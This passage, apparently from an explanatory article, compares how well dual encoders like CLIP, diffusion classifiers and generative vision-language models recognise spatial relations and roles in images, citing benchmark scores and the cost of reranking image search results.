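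Even the advantage on position was modest. On one half of the What's Up photographs, Stable Diffusion 3 was right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing among the four captions at random. It reached 42% after Jeong and colleagues used a small part of the test data to learn which noise strengths to rely on. They used 30 noise strengths per caption, so comparing two captions for one photograph takes 60 runs of the network.

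*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test with computer-drawn shapes, such as a cube to the left of a sphere. The model chose among five captions, two of which named the right shapes in the wrong arrangement. On combinations kept for the final test, CLIP scored 23.8%, a diffusion classifier 24.5% and ViLT, which processes picture and text together, 26.5%. Chance is 20%, but a program that recognised only the shapes could rule out two captions and score 33.3% by guessing among the rest. Training on other combinations raised CLIP to 34.8% and the diffusion classifier to 38.3%, not much above 33.3%. ViLT's result shows that processing a picture and a sentence together isn't enough to recognise relations.

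### Where dual encoders remain in use

Image search is the clearest case because the two kinds of model need different amounts of computation. Suppose a photo library contains 50 pictures of a nurse hugging a patient who isn't hugging back, and 50 with the roles reversed. A dual encoder that ignores roles will rank both kinds about equally for "a nurse hugging a patient", so about half of the top results will be wrong. A search for "people hugging" won't have this problem, since both kinds of picture match.

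A service could reduce such errors by having a generative model check only the 100 highest-ranked pictures, which would cost about 20 cents per search at the price calculated above. This should work for exchanged roles, since pictures showing either arrangement will probably be among the top 100. The check can't recover a picture that the dual encoder ranked below the top 100, for example because it mistook the hug for a dance.

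Developers also use similarity scores to clean training data, discarding web pictures whose captions score too low. This filter removes captions that name the wrong objects, but a caption with the roles reversed scores nearly as high as the correct one, so it stays in and the next model trains on it. The filter might even favour captions that leave out the action, because CLIP often ranked "the girl and the shirt" above "the girl is wearing the shirt".

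Many generative models use a CLIP-type image encoder. Delisle and Perona cite earlier work which found that generative models built on CLIP often failed on pairs of pictures that people easily tell apart but that have nearly the same CLIP vector. However, a weakness in CLIP's matching score need not carry over, because the generative model receives a separate vector for each patch of the image. LLaVA-OneVision uses an image encoder from the SigLIP family, which its developers trained further, and it named the right person in all 176 *ROLECUE* pictures that didn't show chasing.

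Adapting a generative model for search has not solved the problem. Jina-embeddings-v4 is built this way and produces a single vector for each picture or text, which a search service can store. Its group score on *CompoSET* was 8.5%, better than CLIP ViT-B/32 but well below the best dual encoders.
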